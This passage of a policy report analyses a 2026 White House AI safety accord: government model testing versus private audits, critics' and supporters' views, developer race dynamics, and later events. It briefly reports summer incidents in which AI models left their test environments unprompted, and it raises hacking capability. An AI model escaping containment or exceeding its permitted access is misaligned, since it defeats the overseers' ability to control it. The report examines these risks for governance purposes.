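A developer that takes part in both would face two checks. Government testers would assess how dangerous the model is, and the auditor would assess whether the company's controls work. The results could differ. A model might be able to break into a bank's network even though the developer's monitoring worked as designed, and a model that fell below the government's hacking threshold might still escape from a badly built test environment.

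*US spares Chinese AI models from safety testing framework* reports that White House officials had also described the testing framework as favoring cooperation over mandates. CSIS had called the June order light-touch, although it noted that the order gave the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a role in designating covered models. By these accounts, the written policy was already mostly light-touch, so the accord had little to restore there. The export controls on Anthropic and the request to OpenAI were heavier interventions, and the accord contained no promise that officials would not do either again.

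### Supporters and critics

In a post that Basu quoted, Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to take responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang similarly said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including work on making models safer.

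The best evidence for self-policing that week was OpenAI's decision to halt its rollout. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said on CNBC. No law had required OpenAI to stop. But the *Times* report suggested that the company had dismissed its staff's warnings earlier in the year, and outsiders can't know in advance whether it will stop or dismiss warnings next time.

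Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion." In June he had asked for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The accord included outside checks but did not make them mandatory, and it did not promise independent tests of the models themselves. Dean Ball's plan for private auditors was also more demanding than the accord, because the government would have certified the auditors.

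Critics said the accord left too much to the companies. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution on October 7, Wheeler (2026) argued that AI developers could still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had made much the same complaint about the March framework, writing in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself." Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the hacking incidents and warned that their consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation, and an end to the race between developers, which he said burdened the American people.

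Pascal's point about the race is the hardest for the accord's supporters to answer. Each company gains by launching before its rivals, so one that spends an extra month fixing a problem may lose customers to one that does not. A rule with penalties would hold every company to the same delay, but under a voluntary accord only the careful companies run that risk. Regular meetings on shared standards could still narrow the differences between companies.

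Most Republican voters in the Future of Life Institute's May poll had also wanted government testing, which the accord does not provide.

### October to early December

The campaign for stricter limits continued after the accord. On October 13, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI development. This demand is nearly the opposite of the race Trump had described two weeks earlier.

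In November the Justice Department set up a task force on AI misuse. This fits the March framework, in which the White House preferred to punish harmful uses and leave development alone. The task force does not address the summer's accidents, in which the models left their test environments without any outside user telling them to.

Congress had not turned the accord's four layers into law by early December, though the FRONTIER Act would make some of them compulsory. Until Congress passes something like it, a developer can legally decline both the government's test and the private audit. The Commerce Department still has the export-control powers it used in June.
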